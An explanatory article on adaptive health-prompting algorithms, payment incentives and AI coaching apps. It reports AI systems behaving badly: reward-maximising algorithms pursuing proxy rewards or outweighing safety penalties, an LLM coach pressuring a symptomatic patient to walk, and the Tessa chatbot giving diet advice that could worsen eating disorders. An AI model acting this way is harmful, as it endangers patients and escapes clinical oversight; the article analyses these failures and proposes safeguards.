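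The reward was 1 if the patient opened the app within 30 minutes of arriving. The designers wanted to know whether the patient chose low-salt food, but no sensor can detect that. They rejected questionnaires because answering at every shop would be too much work, many answers would be missing, and people's reports might not match what they ate. Laboratory tests of salt intake could not give a result soon after each visit. Salt intake is hard to measure even over longer periods. In an earlier eight-week pilot, *Effects of a Novel Contextual Just-In-Time Mobile App Intervention (LowSalt4Life)*, estimates from single urine samples and a food questionnaire suggested app users had cut their salt intake more than the control group, but 24-hour urine collections showed no significant difference.

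App opening was a reasonable substitute because patients could use the app to find low-salt dishes at the restaurant they had just entered. A window shorter than 30 minutes would have missed patients who opened the app a little later, and a longer one would have counted opens unrelated to the meal.

The designers expected the proxy to work in the early months, when choosing low-salt food was not yet part of the patient's routine. By the final month, a patient who had formed the habit might pick a low-salt soup without opening the app. A reminder could still help maintain the habit, but the algorithm would record it as a failure and might send fewer prompts than the designers wanted. They accepted this because patients would by then be getting used to the prompts and tiring of them. They also planned to check after the trial whether the reward had been suitable.

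That trade-off made sense for patients who had formed the habit. But a patient who has given up and gone back to salty food also leaves the app closed, and may get fewer prompts when reminders could help. The algorithm cannot use its reward to distinguish between these two kinds of patient. An occasional urine test would come too late to train the algorithm, but could show staff which patients had relapsed.

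The main results of the University of Michigan's *LowSalt4Life* trial will not settle whether the algorithm helped. According to the trial's registry entry, the primary and secondary outcomes come from the first two months, before the algorithm replaced the fixed 80% chance. Later measurements are only exploratory.

### Rewards that arrive too late

Designers also use proxies because health outcomes arrive too late to guide the next prompt. In myBPmyLife, the typical participant had 679 decision points in six months. If the only reward had been blood pressure at the end, the algorithm would have had one number for evaluating all 679 choices.

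An algorithm rewarded for a prompt's immediate effects can miss its slower benefits. After six months, people who had the app and prompts as well as a watch and a blood pressure monitor walked 489 more steps a day and ate 285 mg less sodium than people who had only the watch and monitor, although their blood pressure was no lower. Yet the activity prompts had no detectable effect on steps in the following hour. The rest of the app may have produced the improvement, or the prompts may have worked slowly, by teaching people about food or reminding them of their goals. In either case, an algorithm that counted only the steps taken in the hour after each prompt would have treated the prompts as useless.

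The researchers suggest adding intermediate outcomes, such as steps over 24 hours. These would include a walk later in the day, but also more variation unrelated to the prompt. Gonzalez and colleagues mention methods that plan for long-term reward, but these usually need much more data than a patient can provide.

### Too few data from each patient

The designers of LowSalt4Life 2 expected each patient to visit a shop or restaurant two to four times a week, which gives 16 to 32 decision points in the first two months. Five yes-or-no facts about a visit can combine in 32 ways, so an algorithm that treated each combination separately would have at most about one visit per combination to learn from.

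With so few data, an algorithm can treat a coincidence as a pattern. If a patient has made two visits in the rain and opened the app both times, a simple model may predict that the patient will always open it in the rain. Gonzalez and colleagues reduced this risk with starting assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards no effect, and pull harder on complicated combinations of factors. They also needed a rule for situations with no data. If the study had none for cold days, for example, the system could use the probability for cool days.

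Trella and colleagues found one such apparent lesson in Oralytics, the toothbrushing programme. The algorithm seemed to have learned that a morning prompt helped people who brushed poorly, had received prompts at 45% of recent decision points and had not opened the app the day before. The researchers then simulated the trial 500 times, assuming that prompts in that situation had no benefit. The algorithm often produced a similar pattern in these simulations, so the original pattern was probably due to chance. A similar finding did hold up, that evening prompts helped poor brushers who had received few recent prompts.

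### Learning from patients who differ

An algorithm can compensate for sparse data by learning from everyone at once. Oralytics did this with a single shared rule, although the researchers expected people to respond differently from one another. In simulations based on the trial, the average brushing score was slightly higher with the shared rule (69.7 seconds) than with a separate rule for each person (69.4 seconds). Sharing data had no clear benefit for the people who brushed worst, as the lowest quarter of participants scored below about 43.0 seconds with either method.

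A shared rule can also harm a minority without lowering the average. Suppose an evening prompt leads 90 patients to each walk 100 more steps, while ten whose hips hurt by evening overdo it and each walk 300 fewer steps the next day. The average gain is 60 steps, so a shared rule sends the prompt to all 100 patients. If the algorithm had data on hip pain, it could learn to treat the ten differently, but designers often don't know in advance which facts will matter.

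LowSalt4Life 2 used a compromise called partial pooling, in which each patient's rule starts close to the group average and becomes more personal as data accumulate. This protects most patients from wild early guesses. But an unusual patient at first gets prompts that suit other people, and the correction may be slow because updates come only at two and four months.

### Experimenting on patients

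An algorithm can find out whether another prompt is better only by sending it to someone. This is called exploration, and it may leave the patient who gets the prompt worse off while benefiting others. In LowSalt4Life 2, the rules used for the first participants were based on the fewest earlier records, and later participants gained from what the system had learned.

Exploration often does less harm than a badly chosen reward. Suppose the programme with two messages rewards healthier purchases, and the algorithm has learned to prefer the gentle message but still sends the alarming one 5% of the time. Every 1,000 messages then lead to 99 healthier purchases, one fewer than if all were gentle. If the programme instead rewards opens and sends the alarming message 95% of the time, the total falls to 81.

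The right amount of exploration depends on its purpose. LowSalt4Life 2 capped the chance of a prompt at 95% so that the algorithm could keep learning and researchers could measure how the effect changed over time. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* argues that such forced exploration can make sense in a trial, but that the total benefit lost to it grows at a steady rate for as long as it continues. A programme in ordinary use needs only enough information about a patient to make good choices, so it can limit exploration to cases where a better rule might still exist, and the average loss per decision then shrinks over time.

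Exploration is harder to justify when the possible harm is serious or permanent. Zhao argues that an algorithm can learn cautiously during use when it sends low-risk messages, but that decisions about a medicine or device may need prior evidence and close oversight. But a message that persuades a patient to exercise or take a drug can also have serious consequences. The algorithm should therefore experiment only with prompts that a clinician would consider safe for that patient.

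### When following the plan is dangerous

A prompt that was once safe can become unsafe when a patient's health changes. If Ruth develops new chest pain, following a suggestion to walk could strain her heart and delay her call for help. Someone with a flare of joint disease may make a swollen knee worse by trying to reach an old step goal. A step counter shows only that each of them is walking less, and if prompts got them walking before, the algorithm may send more.

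Screening at enrolment does not solve this. The myBPmyLife trial excluded people for whom exercise or a low-salt diet would be unsafe, and VALENTINE excluded high-risk heart patients, but a patient's health can change in the months after she joins.

Adherence can also be harmful when the prescription is wrong. Suppose a hospital doctor tells a man to stop one of his blood pressure tablets because his kidneys are failing, but nobody updates the app. He skips the tablet, as he should, and the programme records a missed dose. If the reward is the number of doses he takes, the algorithm will try different messages until one gets him to take the tablet again. A more persuasive algorithm is therefore more dangerous to him. Zhao makes the general point that a reward based on adherence can fail to reflect whether the treatment helps.

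A programme can reduce this risk by updating its medication list whenever a prescription changes and by offering "my doctor told me to stop" as a reply. That reply should pause the prompts for that tablet until a clinician has checked. The check should be quick because stopping some medicines suddenly is also dangerous.

### Evidence before release

Zhao's review of reinforcement learning in healthcare includes an "evidence ladder", which lists what developers should establish before and after they rely on an algorithm. The right-hand column applies each rung to a walking programme.

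| Rung | Main question | In a walking programme |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem make clinical sense? | Are more steps good for these patients? |
| Identification | Can past data support the comparison? | Did earlier patients get prompts for reasons that the records omit? |
| Estimation | Does the new rule seem better? | Would it beat a simple daily reminder? |
| Stress testing | Does it survive plausible changes? | What happens in winter, or with a different reward? |
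| Prospective study | Does it help in real care? | Do patients in a trial get fitter without more injuries? |
| Lifecycle | Does it go on working? | Does it still help a year after launch? |

An algorithm that scores well on past records has reached only the third rung. Zhao recommends that developers vary the reward as a main part of the analysis. If a small change to the reward produces a very different rule, the developers have found a problem with their definition of success. The programme with two messages would fail this test, because changing the reward from opens to purchases reverses its choice of message.

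### Why clinical exclusions should be hard limits

The first rung also includes deciding which safety rules the algorithm may never break. A developer might try to enforce such a rule by subtracting a large penalty from the reward whenever the system sends an exercise prompt to someone with chest pain. Zhao argues that a penalty is not enough in high-stakes care, because an algorithm that maximises total reward can still break the rule if other gains outweigh the penalty.

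Suppose a prompt earns an average of 50 points through extra walking steps, and the penalty for prompting someone with new chest pain is 1,000 points. If the algorithm estimates a 3% chance that a patient has such pain, the expected penalty is 30 points. This is less than 50, so the algorithm sends the prompt. Out of 1,000 prompts sent at this level of risk, about 30 would reach someone with new chest pain.

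Raising the penalty to 10,000 would stop these prompts, but the algorithm would still send one when the estimated risk was 0.4%, since the expected penalty would be only 40 points. With any finite penalty, a gain in steps can outweigh the risk if the risk is small enough. An algorithm that learns about the penalty only from experience must also prompt people with chest pain before it can learn not to. Penalties are better suited to discouraging too many prompts, as in Oralytics, where one extra message does little harm.

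Some methods instead cap average harm. Zhao warns that this may also not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and that clinical systems may need limits on individual actions and a clinician with the authority to intervene. In a walking programme, if Ruth reported chest pain, such a limit would remove exercise prompts from the list before the algorithm made its random draw. They would stay off the list until a clinician had cleared her, however many extra steps the algorithm predicted. The same limit would have to apply to exploration and to any fallback rule that takes over when the software fails.

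A hard limit works only if the system has the information to apply it. In the example with a 3% risk, the patient has not reported pain, so a rule that depends on a report would not stop the prompt. Zhao proposes that the system should act differently when it is uncertain, for instance by holding back, collecting more information or referring the decision to a person. If a heart patient's steps suddenly halve, the programme could ask about symptoms before it suggests another walk, and alert a clinician if she reports pain or does not answer.

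Someone still has to decide how large a drop should trigger that question, and that decision also trades safety against benefit. But clinicians can make it openly and in advance, whereas a penalty leaves it to the algorithm's estimates. Clinicians can also be too cautious. Exercise helps many people with arthritis, so a rule that blocked walking prompts after any report of joint pain would withhold support from patients who could benefit. It would be better to block the prompts only for a new or worsening problem and have a clinician review the block within a few days.

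## Payments, points and penalties fitted to the patient

Some programmes also offer patients money, points or prizes for following the plan. An algorithm can set the amount for each patient, much as it sets the timing of a prompt. Payment often changes behaviour while it lasts, but it can also tempt patients to hide symptoms, and a data error can cost them money.

### How an algorithm divides a budget

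Most incentive programmes offer everyone the same amount for the same result. Li, Mintz and colleagues (2023) designed an alternative in *An Adaptive Optimization Approach to Personalized Financial Incentives*, using data from Log2Lose, a 24-week pilot trial for people with obesity. Participants weighed themselves on scales that sent each reading to the researchers. Depending on their group, they could earn up to $30 a week for losing weight, for recording what they ate, or for both.

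The alternative starts from a model of how each participant decides what to eat. She weighs her own wish to be lighter and the payment she expects against the discomfort of eating less than she would like. Losing weight strengthens her own motivation, while receiving money makes her more responsive to money. Both effects fade with time. Each week the algorithm goes through three steps:

1. It estimates each participant's motivations from her weight, food records and past payments.
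2. It predicts everyone's final weight under different payment schedules, and looks for the schedules that bring the group closest to its goal within the total budget.
3. It offers this week's amounts, records what happens and starts again.

The algorithm chooses payments *r* to minimise the sum of *L*(*w*) over all participants, while keeping total payments within the budget *G*. Here *w* is a participant's predicted final weight and *L* measures how bad that result is. One version of *L* counts the people who fail to lose 5% of their starting weight, so the algorithm cannot reduce the sum by paying someone who could lose 3% but not 5%. Another version adds up how far each person falls short, so partial progress counts.

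In a simulation based on 47 participants, the personalised schedules matched Log2Lose's results with 20% to 60% of the $5,857 the trial paid out. However, the simulated participants followed the same equations that the algorithm used to predict them. In those equations, payments never weaken a person's own wish to lose weight, and people never look beyond the current week. Real patients might lose some of that wish when they are paid, or hold back now to get a better offer later. *Behavioral Analytics for Myopic Agents* (Mintz, Aswani and colleagues, 2017) had tested an earlier method of this kind, also in a simulated weight-loss programme.

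### Two prices for the same walk

Suppose a programme wants two patients, Frank and Grace, to complete three walks a week, and can offer them $10 a week between them.

| Weekly offer | Chance that Frank completes his walks | Chance that Grace completes hers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 30% |
| $5 | 92% | 45% |
| $10 | 93% | 70% |

If neither Frank nor Grace is paid, the expected number who complete their walks each week is 1.20. Offering each of them $5 raises it to 1.37, and offering Grace the whole $10 raises it to 1.60. The expected weekly cost is similar, at $6.85 for the first offer and $7.00 for the second, but the cost of each additional success falls from about $40 to $17.50. Under the second offer, Grace gets $10 and Frank gets nothing in a week when both complete their walks.

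The case for fitting payments to the patient is that paying someone who would walk anyway buys almost no extra walking. Dizon-Ross and Zucker (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy*, report that more than half the payments in an Indian walking programme rewarded steps that people would have taken without them.

Frank may still feel penalised for being conscientious. A defender of the programme could point out that clinics already give more help to patients who struggle, and that Frank would not resent Grace's extra physiotherapy session. But Frank would like the $10, and he has no use for the extra session.

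Frank also has a reason to feign reluctance. Suppose the programme pays nothing for the first four weeks and bases its later offers on how much patients walk during that time. If Frank stays at home for those four weeks, he can expect about $186 over the next 20 weeks. The programme loses 3.6 weeks of his walking and gets back only 0.6 weeks, and Frank misses exercise that his heart needs.

### Letting patients choose from a menu

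Dizon-Ross and Zucker looked for this kind of gaming in a trial with 6,800 adults in urban India who had diabetes, high blood pressure or early signs of either. In one group, people who walked less at the start got an easier target for the same pay. Few seemed to hold back, and on balance people walked slightly more during the measurement period. The researchers caution that more people might hold back in a larger programme, as they learned how to game it.

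Their main solution was to let participants choose from a menu of daily targets of 10,000, 12,000 or 14,000 steps, with higher targets paying more. Someone like Frank can earn more by walking further, and gains nothing by pretending to be inactive. According to BFI's *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy* (2025), a University of Chicago summary, people with a menu averaged 8,140 steps a day, those with a fixed target of 12,000 averaged 7,720, and those with a pedometer but no payment averaged 7,192. Payment therefore added 80% more steps with the menu than with the fixed target, with no significant rise in cost.

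The 80% figure is uncertain because the unpaid group had only 187 people. In the 2023 draft, the effect of the fixed target was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). There is stronger evidence that the menu worked better than the fixed target, although the trial did not measure health.

A menu also reduces the problem of unequal pay, since everyone gets the same offer. The menu performed about as well as targets that a machine-learning method assigned using everything the researchers knew about each person, so a programme may not need a personalised algorithm. A patient who needs money may choose a target that is unsafe for her, so a clinician should remove such targets before she sees the menu.

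### What happened when programmes paid

Payment has worked in several trials. In *Designing Incentives for Impatient People*, Aggarwal, Dizon-Ross and Zucker found that incentives raised daily steps by about 20% and improved blood sugar in an Indian trial.

In *Financial Incentive–Based Approaches for Weight Loss*, Volpp, John and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 57 people to a lottery, a deposit they could lose, or no incentive. After 16 weeks, the lottery group had lost an average of 13.1 pounds and the deposit group 14.0, compared with 3.9 in the control group. Payments then stopped, and by seven months the incentive groups had regained part of the weight and their losses no longer differed significantly from the control group's.

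A much larger trial found no clear benefit. Volpp, Troxel and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Electronic Reminders, Financial Incentives, and Social Support on Outcomes After Myocardial Infarction*, followed 1,509 people for a year after a heart attack. Patients in the programme group had electronic pill bottles and entered a daily lottery if they had taken their tablets. Their adherence and their rate of readmission for heart and circulatory problems did not differ significantly from those of patients with usual care.

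Payment may also get credit for gains that come from other parts of a programme. *Telemonitoring for the Follow-Up of Obstructive Sleep Apnea Patients Treated with CPAP* (Dusart, Andre and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in people starting to use a CPAP machine, which blows air through a mask to keep the airway open during sleep. Most of the gain in nightly use came without payment. Patients with usual care used the machine for 4.7 hours a night, those who could also see their data online used it for 5.9 hours, and those who were also paid in the first week used it for 6.3 hours.

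### Payment for verified abstinence

Contingency management is a treatment for substance use that rewards patients for verified abstinence. A patient typically gives a urine sample two or three times a week and earns a voucher or a chance to win a prize for each negative sample. The reward grows with each consecutive negative sample and returns to its starting level after a positive or missed one.

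In *Effect of Prize-Based Incentives on Outcomes in Stimulant Abusers*, Petry, Peirce and colleagues (2005) tested prize incentives with 415 people at eight American community clinics. Over 12 weeks, patients who could win prizes averaged 4.4 weeks of continuous abstinence, compared with 2.6 weeks for those with usual care. More of them also stayed in treatment to the end (49% against 35%). The share of submitted samples that tested positive did not differ between the groups, perhaps because people who were using drugs tended to leave or miss tests.

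Some of the benefit seems to last. *Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment* (Ginley, Pfund and colleagues, 2021) combined 23 trials that tested patients after the rewards had ended, typically about 24 weeks later. The odds of abstinence were 1.22 times as high after contingency management as after other treatment. The effect is small, but drug tests confirmed it.

A urine test is a much more direct measure than whether a patient opens an app, but a patient who misses a test because she is in hospital should not lose her progress.

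### Whether payment weakens a patient's own motivation

Many psychologists worry that people who are paid for an activity will come to see the money as their reason for doing it and lose interest when the money stops. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* and found that people who expected a tangible reward for doing a task were less likely to carry on with it in their free time afterwards. Praise tended to have the opposite effect.

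Many of these experiments used puzzles and other tasks that people already enjoyed. Most patients don't enjoy taking a blood pressure tablet, so they have little enjoyment to lose, but a patient who has come to love her morning walk could lose more.

Evidence that payment did harm would have to show paid patients ending up worse than similar patients who were never paid, not just returning to old habits after payment ends. That did not happen in the 2008 weight-loss trial, where the paid groups had still lost at least as much weight as the control group at seven months.

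Evidence on smoking is also reassuring. Notley, Gentry and colleagues (2019), in *Incentives for Smoking Cessation*, combined 33 trials with more than 21,000 participants. Six months or more after the start, people offered incentives were about 1.5 times as likely to have quit. The benefit remained when the reviewers left out trials that were still paying people at the final check.

Payment therefore does not seem to generally weaken motivation for health behaviour, but these averages could hide harm to people who were already well motivated. An algorithm that pays only those who are unlikely to act might avoid that harm, unless people like Frank find out and become discouraged.

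### Lost streaks and forfeited deposits

Many apps reward an unbroken run of good days with points or badges. These cost almost nothing, but one miss wipes out the reward for all the days before it. Someone who takes her tablets on 90% of days, with misses falling at random, has only a 48% chance of a perfect week. If she misses Monday, the streak gives her no reason to take her tablets again until the count restarts.

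Streaks also magnify small recording errors. If a pill bottle fails to record 2% of doses, a patient who takes every dose still has a 45% chance of losing a 30-day streak. A programme can limit the damage by allowing a few misses a month and letting patients correct the record.

With a deposit, patients put up their own money and lose it if they fail. *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) compared deposits with plain rewards among 2,538 people. Rewards were worth up to $800, of which $150 was the participant's own money in the deposit groups. Only 14% of people accepted the deposit, while 90% accepted the reward. As a result, 10.2% of everyone offered a deposit stopped smoking for six months, compared with 15.7% of those offered a reward and 6.0% of those given usual care.

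Deposits seemed to work better than rewards among the minority who would have accepted either. But people without $150 to spare cannot use them, and anyone who tries and fails loses money.

### When insurance depends on measured use

The stakes are higher when a patient can lose the treatment itself. Medicare, the American public insurer for older and disabled people, covers a CPAP machine for a three-month trial. To keep it, patients must use it for at least four hours a night on 70% of nights in a 30-day period, according to CGS Medicare's *Positive Airway Pressure (PAP)* (2013), guidance for clinicians from a Medicare contractor. They must also see a clinician, who records whether their symptoms have improved.

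The contractor's guidance for suppliers, CGS Medicare's *Positive Airway Pressure (PAP)* (2017), makes no exception for near misses. Suppose a woman, in her best 30 days, uses the machine for seven hours on 20 nights and three and a half hours on the other ten. She fails despite 175 hours of treatment, while a man who uses his for four hours on 21 nights and not at all on the other nine passes with 84 hours.

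Insurers are reasonably concerned about paying for CPAP machines that patients do not use. ProPublica's *You Snooze, You Lose* cites studies in which about a third of patients did not use CPAP as directed, and an industry spokeswoman argued that a cheaper treatment might suit these patients better. According to CGS Medicare, most problems with masks and settings appear in the first few days, which leaves time to fix them.

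Kaiser Permanente, a health system in Southern California, does not apply the rule, so patients keep their machines. Of more than 132,000 patients in its records, 51% would have failed Medicare's test, and over a third of those were still using CPAP a year later, according to the American Thoracic Society's *Early CPAP Struggles Don't Predict Treatment Failure, Study Finds* (2026).

That figure overstates how many were likely to be benefiting, because the researchers counted any use at all. The Hospitalist's *CMS CPAP Rule Could Deny Coverage for Some Who Benefit Long Term* reports that, among those who would have failed, about 21% were meeting a two-hour benchmark at one year and about 14% averaged at least four hours. The 21% still amounts to some 14,000 people. Failure was more common among poorer patients, women and people who were not white, so the rule would disproportionately take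 machines from these groups. The study cannot show whether the threat of losing coverage makes patients try harder, because Kaiser's patients did not face that threat.

The four-hour threshold also has a weak scientific basis. Dusart and colleagues note that three large trials found no overall reduction in heart attacks, strokes and similar events from CPAP. Patients who used it for more than four hours did have fewer of these events, but people who faithfully take a placebo also live longer, so CPAP may not be the reason.

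### When the measurement is wrong

CPAP machines measure use fairly well, since they check for breathing as well as whether the power is on. Sending the data is less reliable. A notice from manufacturer ResMed, reproduced in CPAPX's *ResMed myAir Modems and AirSense Devices*, warned that closing 3G phone networks could stop machines from sending data while they were still treating patients normally. Flight mode has the same effect. The cohort study *Patterns and stability of long-term adherence in continuous positive airway pressure therapy* treated missing data as no use and acknowledged that this could be wrong.

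Medicare's rules provide some protection. If a machine cannot send its data, the supplier can read the figures from its screen, or the patient can read them out by phone. A hospital stay pauses the trial period. But these safeguards help only if someone notices the problem before the deadline.

An accurate measurement can still lead to the wrong decision. Eric Umansky, an editor at ProPublica, was using his machine for only about three hours a night because he needed a new mask. The supplier told him that his insurer might not pay for one because he was not using the machine enough. His problem is common, since Dusart and colleagues report that 38% of patients need a different mask within six months. Medicare's rules create a similar problem. A patient who fails a trial can start another after a new examination and sleep study, but Medicare does not pay for accessories during the new trial.

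An adaptive programme that penalised low use could make the same mistake with far more patients. Staff should therefore check the equipment before applying a penalty, and nobody should lose treatment because of missing data alone.

### Offers to patients who need the money

Suppose a programme offers $50 for a walk to a man who is behind on his rent. Some would call this undue pressure, since he can hardly afford to refuse. The usual reply is that refusing leaves him no worse off than if he had never received the offer. Withdrawing it to protect him would take away an option and leave him just as poor. This reply is convincing when the payment is for something safe that he has already agreed to do, such as taking a suitable tablet.

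The argument that a patient is free to refuse a payment is less convincing when the act could hurt him. If his chest feels tight, a $50 reward for walking may persuade him to walk anyway and keep quiet about the pain. The programme could remove this reason to ignore a warning sign by paying him the same amount when he reports a symptom and rests. Some patients would invent symptoms, but a clinician would follow up each report, and a few false reports would do little harm compared with a missed heart attack.

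The freedom to refuse does not protect patients when refusing carries a penalty. A patient who leaves a deposit scheme may lose their own money, and one who stops using a CPAP machine may lose their insurance coverage. Even a reward with no penalty attached can be hard to give up once a family has relied on it for months.

Personalised payments can also give poorer patients less for the same behaviour. If a poor man would walk for $3 and a richer one only for $15, an algorithm designed to limit spending will offer them those amounts. It can estimate the amounts from their responses to earlier offers, without knowing their incomes. The poor man is no worse off than with no offer, but he gets a fifth of the pay for the same walk because he needs the money more. Legal limits aside, a programme can prevent this by giving all patients the same menu of safe options.

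## AI coaches that write their own messages

A coach built on a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can mention a patient's bad night or sore knee, but no clinician has approved its messages in advance. Reading a sample of the messages is a weak substitute for approving them all. If a coach sends each of 1,000 patients one message a day, and one message in 10,000 is dangerous, it sends about 37 dangerous messages a year. A clinician who reads 500 of that year's messages, picked at random, has a 95% chance of seeing no dangerous ones.

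A language model can also argue with a patient who declines a suggestion, whereas a fixed text message can't respond. If Ruth tells an AI coach that she is too tired to walk, it may suggest walking for five minutes instead, then explain why fresh air helps tired people. That could help someone who is merely reluctant, but it could also pressure a heart patient whose tiredness is a symptom into walking. However, Ruth's reply contains information that a step counter doesn't record, and a good coach could use it to stop suggesting walks.

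### Templates, bandits and language models compared

*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of producing a daily message about physical activity. For 28 days, participants answered short questions about their mood, stress and confidence, and wrote a few words about their day. The system then picked one of the five methods at random and sent a message, which the participant rated from 1 (not helpful) to 5 (very helpful). The 54 participants were mostly university students, with an average age of about 22.

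Each message used one of four behaviour-change techniques: asking people to track their activity, describing the benefits of exercise (gain framing), describing the harms of inactivity (loss framing) or comparing people with others.

| Method | What chose the technique | Wording | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random templates | Chance | Fixed text | 2.62 |
| Bandit with templates | Contextual bandit | Fixed text | 2.76 |
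| Language model | Language model | New each time | 3.79 |
| Bandit with language model | Contextual bandit | New each time | 3.79 |
| Language model with history | Language model that also had earlier messages and ratings | New each time | 3.89 |

Participants rated the language-model messages about a point higher than the templates, and ratings did not differ significantly among the three language-model methods. Using the bandit did not detectably improve perceived helpfulness, with either templates or a language model.

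The comparison put the templates at a disadvantage, however. Each of the four techniques had only one fixed text, so participants kept getting the same four messages, whereas VALENTINE had a stock of 284. The templates also did not reflect what participants had just written. One person who had shared the death of a close relative got a generic reply, and another complained, "I gave this whole message for like nothing". Hofer and colleagues suggest that the language models did better mainly because their messages acknowledged what people had said. The gap might narrow with a larger stock of templates, or if participants were not asked for thoughts that the replies would not use.

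Each of the two bandits also learned from fewer than 200 ratings, spread over four techniques and dozens of people, so the result doesn't show that bandits are useless. It shows only that the choice of technique mattered less in this study than whether the message responded to the participant.

When the language model chose the technique, it used gain framing in 60% to 70% of messages, while the bandits spread their choices more evenly. Participants rated gain framing highest, at 3.74 against 2.93 for loss framing. Some of that gap arose because language models wrote so many of the gain-framed messages, and adjusting for this reduces it from 0.81 to 0.53. Favouring gain framing was therefore reasonable on average, but rarely trying other techniques leaves little data on which patients respond better to them. Several of the nine interviewees liked receiving messages that used techniques they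 would not have picked themselves. Hofer and colleagues propose instructing the model to try something new about every tenth message, but they have not yet tested this.

### What helpfulness ratings leave out

Participants rated each message soon after getting it, so someone could give it a 5 without becoming more active. Like app opens, the rating is a proxy, and it can favour the wrong message. If a coach tells an anxious patient that her dizziness is nothing to worry about, she may find the message very helpful even if she needs a doctor.

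Ratings also depend on what people believe about the source. The nine interviewees ranked ten of their messages, then ranked the same messages again after learning how the system had produced each one. Messages from the language model without history fell by about 0.6 places on average, and those from the bandit with templates rose by about as much.

Haag and colleagues collected favourable ratings of GPT-4's messages, but these are even less direct evidence about health outcomes because the patients were invented, so none could ignore a message or develop chest pain on a suggested walk. The ratings are a good reason to test such messages on real patients, though they cannot show that the messages would be safe.

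### Reading a patient's state from his own words

In Karine and Marlin's method, the language model only blocks prompts that do not suit the patient's description of their day. It cannot write a prompt or choose a different one, so every prompt the patient receives still comes from the programme's approved list. ChatGPT wrote 1,000 descriptions for the test, half about people who could walk and half about people who could not. The largest of three language models made the right decision 99.9% of the time, and the two smaller ones 88% and 92%. Most of the smaller models' mistakes were needless blocks, which are safer than prompting someone who is unfit to walk.

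Real patients' condition would be harder to judge. The test descriptions were mostly clear-cut, such as "I feel energized" or "My knee hurts", whereas a heart patient might write "bit tight in the chest but fine". The simulated patients also always reported a problem as soon as they became unable to walk. Karine and Marlin acknowledge that real people may not reply when something serious has happened. The system uses the latest description until a new one arrives, so if a patient writes "I feel great" on Monday and nothing afterwards, it could still allow prompts on Thursday, when the patient is in bed with chest pain.

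The most accurate model did not produce the most steps in the simulation. Karine and Marlin suggest that blocked prompts gave the simulated patients a rest from messages, which made later messages work better. If so, a less accurate model could produce more steps by blocking prompts needlessly, and a high step count would be poor evidence of a system's accuracy.

Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, tested how well language models can stand in for patients. They had five models predict how people would respond in four behaviour-change studies, three on smoking and one on mental well-being, and compared the predictions with what participants did. The models predicted about as well as human raters, but neither matched the real data. Simulated patients can therefore help designers discard poor ideas but cannot replace a trial.

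### A blood-pressure app with a coach and rewards

News reports in September 2026 described lower blood pressure with an AI coaching app that offers incentives. They probably refer to the ELFIE-HYPERTENSION trial, but this is unconfirmed. *The ELFIE-HYPERTENSION Trial* (ESC, 2026), a page from the European Society of Cardiology's congress on 30 August, describes it as an international randomised trial of an "artificial intelligence enhanced and gamified" programme. Another trial in the same session, *Blood pressure management with an artificial intelligence-enhanced app and wearable devices* (ESC, 2026), is a less likely match because its title doesn't mention rewards.

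According to a trial registration on the website Syfrah, ELFIE-HYPERTENSION was open to adults up to 75 whose systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) was at least 140 mmHg. Their clinicians also had to judge that these patients needed to take their medicine more reliably. The app included a coach that answers questions in a chat box and sends personalised videos, step counts, optional family support and a rewards score.

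Because the trial assigned people at random, a lower average in the app group would be good evidence that the whole package works. It would not show that the coach contributed anything, since that group also had the rewards and the other features. To test the coach's contribution, researchers would need a group that got everything except the coach.

Studies without a control group support much weaker conclusions. An ESC abstract on Elfie describes a 12-month observational analysis of readings that users in three countries entered themselves. It included only people whose blood pressure was high at the start. Blood pressure varies from day to day, so people chosen for a high reading tend to have lower ones later even without treatment. The same problem affects a study of a different AI coach. HealthDay's *AI-Based Health Coaching Aids Blood Pressure Management* (2024) reports that the systolic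 pressure of its 141 users fell by an average of 5.6 mmHg after 12 weeks. Newswise's *AI Health Coach Lowers Blood Pressure and Boosts Engagement* (2024) describes the study as a single-arm trial, meaning that everyone got the coach.

A trial of cash prizes shows that such a fall can be misleading. In NYU Langone's *Financial Incentives Doubled Medication Use*, patients who had opened their pill bottle the day before could win $5 to $50 in a daily draw. The prizes doubled regular pill-taking, but blood pressure fell by a similar amount in the prize and control groups.

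The review *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* describes a better test of a conversational coach. Persell and colleagues gave 333 people with uncontrolled blood pressure either a coaching app or a tracking app with home monitoring. After six months, systolic pressure was 2.0 mmHg lower with the coach, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 4.9 lower to 0.8 higher. A modest benefit is possible but unproven. People with the coach did become significantly more confident about controlling their blood pressure, so a coach can raise patients' confidence without clearly improving their health. The coach ran on proprietary algorithms, and a current language model might do better or worse.

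### What happened with Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). Researchers designed it to guide people at risk of an eating disorder through a short course on body image, using prewritten replies. In a randomised trial of 700 women, it modestly reduced concerns about weight and shape. It was not meant to treat eating disorders or replace a counsellor.

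In spring 2023, NEDA announced that it would close its telephone helpline, which drew public attention to the chatbot, Tessa. In late May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa and published its advice, which was to lose one to two pounds a week, eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, and weigh herself regularly. Such advice can encourage an eating disorder in someone who has one, though a dietitian might give it to some other patients. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, got similar replies. NEDA at first disputed Maxwell's account, then took Tessa offline.

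Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, said it had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature in 2022 and that its contract allowed this. NEDA said that nobody had told it about the change and that it would not have approved it. The trial had tested the prewritten version, so its good results did not apply to the version that gave Maxwell diet advice. A member of the public, rather than Cass or NEDA, found the fault.

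### Five failures and the safeguards against them

An AI coach can give wrong medical advice, for instance by telling a patient that she may skip a heart tablet before exercise. According to the Elfie trial's registration, its coach "does not provide medical advice". That limit protects patients only if the software enforces it, and there appears to be no published test of this. Karine and Marlin's method avoids the problem by never letting the language model write to the patient, but the evidence for it comes only from simulation. It also lacks the personal replies that Hofer and colleagues' participants valued.

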